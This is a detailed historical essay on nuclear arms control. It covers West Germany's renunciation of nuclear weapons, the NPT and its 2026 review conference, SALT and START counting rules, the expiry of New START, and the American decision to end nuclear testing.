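For the Soviet Union, a West German bomb would have threatened the division of Germany, which no treaty had settled. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work Cameron draws on, interprets Soviet pressure on West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 partly as a warning against such a bomb. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, thought Moscow might treat a West German nuclear force as grounds for war.

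By mid-1961 President Kennedy was considering a trade in which the Soviet Union would guarantee Western rights in Berlin and West Germany would renounce nuclear weapons, but he was unwilling to force this on an ally. After the Cuban missile crisis the parties reached much the same result without writing it down. The 1963 test ban made a West German bomb harder to develop, the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and the United States promised to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently. The force was a reward for not building nuclear weapons, and West Germany risked losing it if it built them.

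West Germany also wanted a say in NATO's nuclear planning. The United States had proposed a shared nuclear fleet with mixed crews from several allies and an American veto over its use. Soviet leaders would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed such a fleet. In the second half of 1966, with China still testing and India apparently moving towards a bomb, both sides compromised. The United States quietly dropped the plan for the fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted a permanent West German seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group.

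The negotiators also kept the wording of Articles I and II loose enough to permit an existing arrangement in which the United States trained allied crews to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. By the end of 1966 Soviet diplomats had stopped asking for an explicit ban on it. West Germany could therefore join the treaty and still take part in delivering nuclear weapons, as long as the United States controlled them until war came.

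West Germany ratified the treaty only in 1975, so the bargain took well over a decade to complete. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald, asks how much of the restraint came from the American promise and how much from the troops who made it believable. In 2025 Germany, which still had no nuclear weapons of its own, was among several European states that wanted nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

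### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

Kennedy made his forecast of 15 to 25 nuclear states at a news conference on 21 March 1963. There were four at the time, and he also said he was "haunted" by the thought of ten by 1970 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There are now nine: the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

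The NPT cannot fully explain why fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had feared. In 1970, when the treaty had only just come into force, there were five declared nuclear powers, or six with Israel, instead of the ten he had warned of. Either Kennedy had overestimated how many countries wanted the bomb, or alliances and American pressure were already holding them back.

McNamara named eight countries that might soon acquire nuclear weapons: China, India, Israel, South Africa, West Germany, Japan, Australia and Sweden. The first four built them while not party to the NPT, and South Africa later dismantled its own. The other four joined the treaty and never built a bomb.

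This record is impressive, and CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But a government that wanted a bomb had good reason to stay out, so the states that joined may already have decided against one. West Germany, Japan and Australia also had American protection, which might have been enough to dissuade them without the treaty. Sweden had no such alliance, so of the four it best supports the view that other motives mattered.

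Statistical work has not settled whether the NPT reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with differing results, and questions whether statistical methods can provide an answer. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaty and superpower enforcement together substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, puts more weight on supply, arguing that countries selling nuclear technology will compete for buyers unless stronger powers stop them.

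The treaty probably had the most effect on states that were undecided about building a bomb. Inspections made it easier for them to trust their neighbours, and signing made it more embarrassing to change course. The treaty also gave the United States a rule to cite when it put pressure on friendly governments. It did little to stop a government that wanted a bomb badly enough to stay out of the treaty.

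### Holdouts and North Korea's exit

*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) records that the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The IAEA lists France, India, Brazil and Argentina among the abstainers. France and China did not join until 1992, although the treaty would have let them keep their weapons from the start. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. They could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, so they would have to disarm while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states did not.

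North Korea is the only state to have withdrawn from the treaty. It joined in 1985 and announced in March 1993 that it would leave, after inspectors found that its declared plutonium did not match their measurements. It suspended the withdrawal a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed that only one day of notice remained. It tested a bomb in October 2006, and SIPRI estimates that it now has about 60 warheads.

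The notice clause therefore gave almost no useful warning. The inspectors had given a much better warning in the early 1990s, more than a decade before the test, but other governments could not agree on a response that stopped the programme. North Korea's exit also exposed a weakness in Article IV. A member may lawfully build reactors and fuel plants under safeguards, which adds to its latent capacity to make weapons, and then leave the treaty.

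Iran may test this again. The United States and Israel attacked it in 2025 and in February 2026. By November its parliament was debating withdrawal from the treaty and a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Members had drafted several withdrawal bills and were waiting for the country's authorities to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

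### The 1995 extension and the quarrel over Article VI

The NPT originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its parties would decide whether to extend it for a fixed period or for good. At a conference on 11 May 1995, they extended it indefinitely. In return, the nuclear powers committed to a comprehensive test ban, among other things. The conference also called for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

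Non-nuclear states gave up important leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. If it had been extended for a series of fixed terms, they could have demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal, much as Japan used the approaching end of the naval treaties to demand parity. A dissatisfied state can still leave by itself, or withhold its agreement at the review conferences held every five years.

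Many non-nuclear states say the five have never honoured Article VI. The number of warheads has fallen since the end of the Cold War, but SIPRI counted 12,187 in January 2026 and expects the total to start rising as dismantlement slows and deployments increase. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads. Their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

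The nuclear states answer that Article VI binds them to negotiate, and each blames another for the lack of talks. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States said all five shared the duty and that it had proposed multilateral talks. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. Russia and China also regretted that the United States had not taken up talks on replacing New START.

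The wording makes a violation hard to prove, since a state can negotiate in good faith and fail. That defence is weaker when the main powers are not negotiating. *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (Scheinman, 2021) finds only thin evidence that steps towards disarmament affect whether other states comply with non-proliferation. This finding is consistent with the idea that most members stay in the treaty for their own security, but it does not refute their complaint that the nuclear states broke a promise.

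### The 2026 review conference

The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft to the delegates because he knew they would not all accept it. The main obstacle was the statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American delegates insisted on criticism of Iran. Iranian delegates rejected the statement and objected that the draft no longer included a condemnation of the attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites.

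Despite their differences, the five nuclear-weapon states cooperated to protect their own position. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the later draft also no longer included the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not mean indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

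They no longer agreed on how to treat other countries' weapons programmes. The conference president dropped a paragraph on North Korea's programme, apparently because Russia objected. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran then blocked his attempt to save at least an agreement on how to run future reviews. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, joint pressure on states seeking nuclear weapons makes it safe for others to forgo them. Members will next review the treaty in 2031.

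## The United States accepts nuclear parity: SALT, START and after

At the signing of the NPT on 1 July 1968, President Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting their own long-range missiles and missile defences. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia seven weeks later delayed the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November 1969. By the end of that year the Soviet Union had 1,053 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States had 1,054.

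### The American lead in missiles disappears

The table uses yearly estimates from *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris, Arkin and Cochran 1987). Launchers are missile silos and submarine tubes, but warheads include those on bombers.

| End of year | US missile launchers | Soviet missile launchers | Soviet share | US warheads | Soviet warheads | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
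| 1962 | 347 | 102 | 29% | 3,267 | 634 | 19% |
| 1964 | 1,227 | 252 | 21% | 4,180 | 974 | 23% |
| 1966 | 1,564 | 411 | 26% | 4,607 | 1,107 | 24% |
| 1968 | 1,710 | 1,047 | 61% | 4,839 | 1,758 | 36% |
| 1970 | 1,710 | 1,678 | 98% | 4,960 | 2,375 | 48% |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 2,050 | 120% | 7,601 | 2,747 | 36% |
| 1976 | 1,710 | 2,388 | 140% | 10,436 | 3,651 | 35% |
| 1980 | 1,646 | 2,388 | 145% | 10,608 | 7,494 | 71% |

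The United States stopped adding missile launchers in 1967, and the Soviet Union passed its total during 1971. In his foreign policy report that year, reprinted as *The strategic balance*, President Richard Nixon wrote that the United States had held "a clear margin of superiority" until the late 1960s.

The Soviet Union had gained a great deal by waiting. When it refused the American freeze offer of 1964, it had about 152 missile launchers, a fifth as many as the United States' 757. The freeze it signed eight years later allowed it more launchers than the United States.

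### The interim agreement of 1972

In Moscow on 26 May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement that froze missile launchers for five years. *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the levels at which launchers were frozen.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
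| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, maximum | 710 | 950 |

A country could exceed its starting number of launchers at sea only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one, so the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union, or 38% more. The Soviet total included launchers under construction, while the United States had none. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that 2,043 Soviet launchers were in operation that October, so the "freeze" left room for about 315 more.

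American officials accepted these numbers partly because the agreement did not limit bombers, of which the United States had 457 and the Soviet Union 157, or American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Soviet negotiators had wanted to count any weapon that could reach their territory.

The most important omission was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970. Over the next six years it raised the number of warheads on its missiles from 1,900 to 6,832 without adding a launcher. The Soviet share of all warheads fell from 48% to 35% over the same period, even though the Soviet share of launchers rose. American officials had planned this substitution of warheads for launchers before they signed.

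In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, sent the president a memorandum, *Analysis of Strategic Arms Limitation Proposals*, with a staff paper comparing the options. The paper's first objective was an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". The other two were to save money and to reduce uncertainty. The staff doubted that the options under study would achieve these objectives. They calculated that a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences would leave American power to retaliate about the same but raise Soviet power to retaliate by over 70%, equivalent to more than 40 million additional American deaths. The option they preferred kept MIRVs, bombers and 500 defensive missiles, but they found it hard to see why the Soviet Union would accept it. The savings would also be small, with average yearly spending on American strategic forces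 falling from $15.85 billion to about $14.7 billion.

Kissinger also told Nixon that a limit might encourage building, because each side might feel it had to build as much as the agreement allowed, just as people under wartime rationing buy their full allowance whether they need it or not.

Another reason to sign was that the Soviet Union was still building missiles, adding about 200 land-based ones a year during the talks, according to FAS. But Norris and colleagues estimate that the yearly increase fell from 308 in 1970 to 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, so the freeze on silos may have prevented less construction than it appeared to. Nixon had noticed a slowdown by early 1971, but could not tell whether it was restraint or a pause before a new type of missile.

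The agreement hardly slowed the Soviet buildup at sea. The Soviet Union had been adding 90 to 96 submarine launchers a year, and going from its 1972 level to the limit of 950 in five years meant adding about 89 a year. In exchange, it had to scrap old land-based missiles, and it cut its land-based force from 1,587 missiles in 1975 to 1,398 in 1978.

The United States' alternative to a freeze on launchers was to build more of them, but successive administrations faced opposition in Congress to new nuclear weapons. The freeze therefore ruled out few launchers that the United States was likely to build before 1977.

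By keeping MIRVs out of the 1972 agreement, the United States gained a large lead in them for several years, then lost much of it. The Soviet Union deployed its first land-based missile with MIRVs in 1974, and because many of its missiles were larger than American ones, they could carry more warheads. The number of Soviet warheads doubled between 1976 and 1980. A ban on MIRVs in 1972 would have prevented this. Some American officials had argued for a ban, but the Soviet Union might not have agreed to one before it had tested a MIRV of its own.

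### Why the Pentagon wanted a strict limit on missile defences

Supporters of the ABM Treaty often described it as a bargain to keep both countries vulnerable to retaliation. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that the American defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, supported low limits for a different reason.

Laird and Packard believed the United States was ahead in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing, and would eventually build far better missile defences than the Soviet Union. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen major sites. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at SALT, opposed building any missile defences because they thought it would upset the nuclear balance.

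In August the Senate split 50-50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. By autumn Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, and they began to argue for a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the two sites Congress had authorised. This brought them close to Rogers and Smith, who wanted few sites or none. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two bases for each country, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the idea of low limits.

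That summer, debate in the Senate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they defended missile silos. Laird and Packard regretted the April offer, and in 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. American negotiators pursued this demand for most of a year and came down to two for one, but the Soviet Union held to equal numbers. Laird and Packard then proposed that the United States put thousands of short-range interceptors beside its silos while the Soviet Union remained limited to its one site around Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger rejected this because they thought the Soviet Union would accept only equality. The treaty allowed each country two bases.

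The Pentagon's demands rose and fell with its estimate of what Congress would fund, which is good evidence for Maurer's interpretation. The treaty also let the American programme continue. A complete ban would have been easier to verify, but Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating to keep the right to operate a base and test equipment. The treaty did not restrict research on newer technologies, short of testing, and it included a withdrawal clause.

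According to Cameron's *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a Soviet scientific committee decided by October 1967 that a national defence against missiles was technically impossible. Neither government expected to build a large system soon, because the Americans thought they could not get the money and the Soviets thought they could not make it work. Kissinger's staff had also predicted that the Soviet Union would be very interested in a ban, since it had few bombers and relied on its missiles getting through. A ban let each side stop a rival programme it feared while giving up little itself.

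Laird and Packard were right about Congress. The one American missile defence base, in North Dakota, operated for only a few months before closing in 1976. In June 2002 the United States left the ABM Treaty to build new missile defences.

### The demand for equal numbers

The lower American numbers in the interim agreement angered Senator Henry Jackson. In September 1972 Congress approved the agreement but added Jackson's amendment, which asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones.

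President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The Soviet Union dropped its claim for compensation for American aircraft in Europe, and the United States dropped its demand for cuts in the largest Soviet missiles. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept both ceilings. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the United States did not ratify it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, but both countries pledged to comply with it, and the United States renounced its pledge in 1986.

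At the end of 1974 the Soviet Union had 2,423 missiles and bombers in its forces, very close to the ceiling. The United States had 2,106. Several hundred bombers in storage also counted towards its limit, but it still had room to build. It never filled the gap, and by 1980 its operational total had fallen to 2,022. American politicians had insisted on a right that the country did not fully use, as with the cruiser quotas of 1930.

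Equal numbers did not satisfy the critics, because Soviet missiles had greater throw-weight: they could lift heavier payloads, and so carry more warheads. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, argued that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy most American land-based missiles in a first strike. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), some intelligence projections were that it would have as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Norris and colleagues estimate that it had 6,420 in 1985, less than half that number.

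People who held this fear also overlooked most of the American arsenal. According to an American estimate for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States had 24% on land-based missiles and 50% on submarines, which were hard to find. A limit on land-based missiles would therefore restrict the Soviet Union far more.

### START and the uncounted warheads

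President Reagan proposed such a limit in May 1982. Both countries would cut the warheads on their missiles by at least a third, to equal levels, and keep no more than half of them on land. Reagan was under pressure from the nuclear freeze movement at home and protests in Europe. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told him that a dramatic proposal would put him "on the side of the Angels".

These became the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). Cameron argues that the United States used them to seek military primacy under the name of "strategic stability". The term originally described a balance in which each side could survive an attack and retaliate, so that neither had a reason to strike first. Reagan's officials used it mainly to condemn large Soviet missiles. The officials presented new American submarine missiles, bombers and cruise missiles as stabilising because they would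 survive an attack, and said little about these weapons' growing ability to destroy Soviet silos.

Cameron compares the two countries' positions in 1985 with the treaty they signed in July 1991.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | Treaty of 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits, tied to missile cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Special cuts | No special cuts | Half of the Soviet force, leaving 154 |
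| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | No limits | A ban | Declarations of up to 880 nuclear missiles, outside the main limits |
| Long-range cruise missiles on bombers | Allowed | A ban | Allowed, with many uncounted |
| Mobile land-based missiles | A ban | Allowed | Allowed, up to 1,100 warheads |

The main ceilings were equal, at 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. But a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it carried. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although a B-52 could carry 20 of the missiles. The United States could deploy 3,000 cruise missiles on those bombers, and only 1,500 would count toward the warhead ceiling.

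The Soviet Union received a similar allowance. Each of its first 180 cruise-missile bombers counted as eight warheads but could carry 16 missiles, so it could deploy 2,880 missiles that counted as only 1,440 warheads. Soviet analysts expected their country to deploy only about 1,600 of these missiles. They estimated that under the treaty the United States could have more than 8,300 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,400. American officials expected a wider gap, with 9,500 American warheads and about 7,000 Soviet ones. On these estimates, a nominally equal ceiling would have left the Soviet Union with 74% to 89% of the American total.

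Scoring a treaty against opening positions can mislead, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. It also gives every issue the same weight, even though mobile missiles, on which the Soviet Union won most of what it wanted, were central to its plans for surviving an attack. Still, the private record supports Cameron. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan that "we want to affect their force structure", and later admitted he was not sure he could explain why the Soviets had accepted the rule on bombers. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds" compared with his own.

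Gorbachev thought small advantages meant nothing when either country could destroy the other. He told his colleagues in 1987 that if they started matching the Americans rifle for rifle, they could forget about building socialism. He also hoped that large concessions would bring American ones in return. As the economy failed, he needed to cut military spending, and by the summer of 1991 he was hurrying to finish the treaty before a summit where he hoped to secure Western aid. Some of his diplomats wanted fewer silo-based missiles anyway, because they thought American weapons could destroy missiles in silos.

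The Soviet Union broke up five months after START was signed, which did much more for American primacy than any counting rule. The later treaties also mostly limited offensive weapons but not defences. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 treaty that would have abolished land-based missiles with MIRVs. Both countries still agreed that year to cut their strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each.

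### New START and its expiry

New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, set equal limits on each country's strategic forces. Devyatkin (2026), in *Strategic Prudence and Extending New START*, lists them:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not

Inspectors visited each country up to 18 times a year, and both countries met the limits by the deadline in February 2018. In 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and stopped inspections and data exchanges. The United States suspended its own part in verification that June. Both said they would keep to the treaty's limits, although the State Department reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts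 of 2024.

In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires", and that he wanted a better agreement with more countries in it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump turned down Putin's offer and that nothing has replaced the treaty.

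New START limited only deployed warheads, and the United States kept others in reserve. *Life After New START* (Albertson 2025) says that American negotiators secured terms that would make it easier for the United States to expand its arsenal after the treaty ended. The United States can put reserve warheads back on missiles that carry fewer than they could, and convert launchers back to nuclear use. The treaty left this latent capacity in place, which gives the United States some protection against a Russian breakout. But the work takes time and money, and Albertson doubted that the United States could go far beyond the limits in the first year. Russia has working production lines for missiles and warheads but a weaker economy. In Albertson's view, China was the only one of the three countries really racing, and New START had never covered it.

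### China's refusal to negotiate from below

China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts to their much larger arsenals. SIPRI estimated in January 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. A freeze at those levels would have held China to 16% of the American stockpile, a worse ratio than the one the Soviet Union refused in 1964.

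Trump said in November 2026 that when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 American ones. He called that "a hard thing to do". On the 2025 figures, the cut would leave China with 35% as many weapons as the United States, even if China built no more.

An equal ceiling might suit China better, since it could build up to the limit. It would be harder for the United States, which would face two rivals, each with as many warheads as it had. The US Navy's General Board objected to a naval ratio for the same reason when Britain and Japan were still allies. Albertson advises the United States to accept no numerical limits unless both Russia and China do, and to settle for exchanging information if only one of them will negotiate. Under that condition, China's refusal is also an obstacle to a new treaty between the United States and Russia.

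American and Chinese officials last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China did not continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's statement for the meeting did not repeat China's demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. This may mean China is more willing to negotiate, but the three leaders set out no steps towards limits. Their countries have also discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

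## Why the United States agreed to stop nuclear testing

SALT and START limited how many weapons each superpower could deploy, but not what its laboratories could test. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, set a loose limit on tests by banning underground explosions of more than 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The two countries did not ratify it until 1990, but the American laboratories kept to the limit from 1974.

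The United States lost little by stopping nuclear tests. Bruce Tarter, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997) that he still had great confidence in the most powerful warheads, even though his scientists could no longer test them at full yield. The scientists had tested many such weapons before 1974, understood the physics, and could rely on the judgement of the weapons' designers.

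President Jimmy Carter came close to agreeing to a ban on all nuclear tests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), he pulled back when opponents argued that the country needed tests to check its existing weapons and develop new ones.

By the time the five recognised nuclear powers stopped testing in 1996, the United States had carried out half of their 2,045 tests.

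| | Tests | Share of American total | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 100% | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 69% | October 1990 |
| France | 210 | 20% | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | 4% | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 4% | July 1996 |

India had tested once, in 1974. When other countries condemned China's test of October 1993, China replied that it had tested only 39 times, compared with 1,054 times for the United States (including 24 joint tests with Britain). It added that it needed a few more tests to make its weapons safe and reliable.

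### The moratoria and the law of 1992

The Soviet Union stopped testing first. As von Hippel recounts in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019), Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium in August 1985 and kept to it through 1986, although President Reagan did not join it. The Soviet military then pressured him into allowing tests again. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and public anger forced the main Soviet test site to close. The Soviet Union tested only once more at its Arctic site, in October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced a second moratorium, which President Boris Yeltsin of Russia extended. France began its own in April 1992.

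With the Cold War over, the United States had less need for new warheads, and many members of Congress wanted to match the Russian pause. Congress passed the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment, and President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed it on 2 October 1992. It stopped American tests for nine months, then allowed up to 15 more, only to fix specific safety or reliability problems. After September 1996, it banned all tests unless another country tested.

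As in 1958, countries rushed to test before the announced closing date. China carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, about a sixth of all its tests. France carried out six in less than five months.

### Clinton turns down the last fifteen tests

In the spring of 1993 the laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. Livermore and Los Alamos, which design the nuclear parts of warheads, would get six each, and Britain would get three. O'Leary surprised her staff by asking for a review first, and invited four outside experts. One of them, von Hippel, had long opposed testing. He and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, doubted that the proposed tests met the terms of the law. The only new safety feature proposed was a less sensitive explosive for submarine warheads. The Navy did not want it because it could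 make the warheads heavier and shorten the range of its missiles. The laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about the reliability of any weapon.

The physicist Sidney Drell favoured the tests because he thought that the Senate would not approve a test ban treaty without the support of the laboratory directors, and that the directors would want the tests in return.

O'Leary decided against testing. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all disagreed with her, but Clinton took her side. In July 1993 he said that more tests would bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but would undercut American efforts against proliferation and ensure that other countries resumed testing. He did not resume testing when China tested in October 1993. He extended the moratorium three times, the last time until a treaty came into force.

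### Zero, four pounds or 500 tons

Talks on a comprehensive ban opened in Geneva in January 1994. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) counts scope among their critical issues, along with verification and entry into force. Scope meant how small an explosion had to be for the treaty to permit it. For 18 months the American negotiators wanted an exception for hydronuclear experiments, in which the nuclear reaction releases less energy than four pounds of TNT. In 1995 the Pentagon proposed allowing tests with yields of up to 500 tons of TNT, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

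The figure of 500 tons is about the smallest yield that can show whether boosting has begun in a modern warhead. Boosting happens in the warhead's first stage, the primary, which is a hollow plutonium shell containing a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Explosives crush the shell inwards until a chain reaction starts. The chain reaction heats the gas until it fuses, and the fusion releases neutrons that greatly speed up the chain reaction. The boosted primary then sets off a second stage, which supplies most of the warhead's yield.

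Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, wanted more than that. He told the Senate that one or two tests a year would be useful, that 10 kilotons would be enough in most cases, and that one kiloton would help substantially. Tarter put the minimum useful yield for checking reliability at 500 tons, and thought a few pounds would help with safety. Hecker recalls in a 2001 interview (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*) that most officials at a 1995 conference on the subject favoured a limit of a few hundred tons. His own laboratory also valued the four-pound experiments, but Livermore thought them less important.

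JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, completed a study of these options, *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995), on 3 August 1995. The study found that the United States could have high confidence in its existing warheads, based on more than 1,000 tests. The country had carried out about 150 of these on modern weapon types in the previous 20 years, more than three times as many tests as China carried out in its whole history.

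They then considered what smaller tests would add:

- Hydronuclear experiments require such drastic changes to the primary that they say little about how the real one performs. At best they confirm that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion, and the panel saw no need to confirm that again.
- Tests of up to 100 tons show part of what happens before boosting, but the results are "possibly misleading".
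- Tests of up to 500 tons could add to confidence, but only if they continued indefinitely, because the parts most in need of testing would be replacements made years later. A treaty that allowed this would no longer be a comprehensive ban.
- A fault serious enough to need a test would probably need one of more than 10 kilotons, which none of the proposed exceptions would permit.

Drell and colleagues concluded that the United States could accept a permanent ban as long as it could withdraw if an unexpected fault appeared. They assumed that the country would not want new warhead designs.

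### The decision of 11 August 1995

Eight days later Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear tests of any yield. Robert Bell of the National Security Council gave the reasons in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995). All the agencies agreed that the country would not need tests once stockpile stewardship, the programme for maintaining warheads without test explosions, was fully running, in about ten years. The Pentagon wanted the 500-ton exception only in case a critical warhead developed a fundamental fault before then. But the Geneva conference worked by consensus, and Bell thought other countries were very unlikely to accept 500 tons. France had indicated the day before that it would accept zero, while Russia still wanted tens of tons.

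Clinton dealt with the same risk by reserving the right to leave the treaty. The *Fact Sheet* from the State Department's International Information Programs lists six safeguards. The first five were a stewardship programme, modern laboratories, the ability to resume testing, better monitoring of other countries' tests, and better intelligence on their weapons. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a critical type of warhead with high confidence. The first of the Joint Chiefs' safeguards in 1963 had been an aggressive programme of underground tests, which the stewardship programme was now meant to replace.

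The laboratory directors also had to certify the warheads every year. Hecker had warned that a director would find it hard to admit to a president that he had lost confidence in a weapon. Being asked every year would make it easier. Hecker still thought any president would find it extremely difficult to use the withdrawal clause, and he took the decision to mean the end of testing.

Bell called the decision unanimous and said that nobody had been overruled. Florick (1996), in *"Low Yield" Nuclear Experiments*, describes a dispute in which the State and Defense departments wanted small tests and the Energy Department overruled its own laboratories. Florick was an Air Force officer who opposed the decision, but Hecker's recollections support him on what the laboratories wanted. The two accounts are compatible if the agencies disagreed until the safeguards were offered and then agreed to the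 decision.

### What a ban denies a follower

A country can build a basic fission bomb without testing it. The United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima, and South Africa stockpiled several weapons it had never tested. But untested bombs are less powerful than they could be, and their extra size and weight make them harder to put on a missile.

To make a warhead small, designers leave little room for error. If boosting fails, the primary may be too weak to set off the second stage, and most of the yield is lost. A country that has never tested such a design cannot be sure it works. India, for example, announced in 1998 that it had tested a thermonuclear (fusion) device. In 2009 a former official said the device had fallen short of its intended yield and that India needed more tests, while other officials insisted it had worked.

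The ban denied the United States new designs too. Hecker said he would not certify a new compact, high-yield warhead without testing it. But the American government had decided in 1992 not to develop any, and it already had several proven types. Florick criticized the ban but thought the United States was probably in the best position to stop testing, because it had the best computer models and a stockpile in good condition. China said it lacked the computers to do the same work in a laboratory.

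In 2001, Hecker thought the treaty's main effect had been to freeze China's weapons programme. China had far fewer and less advanced weapons than the United States, so it had more to learn from tests. It could also make little use of any stolen American designs without testing them. "Freeze" may be too strong, since the treaty came after China's late burst of testing, which analysts thought involved warheads for two new missile systems.

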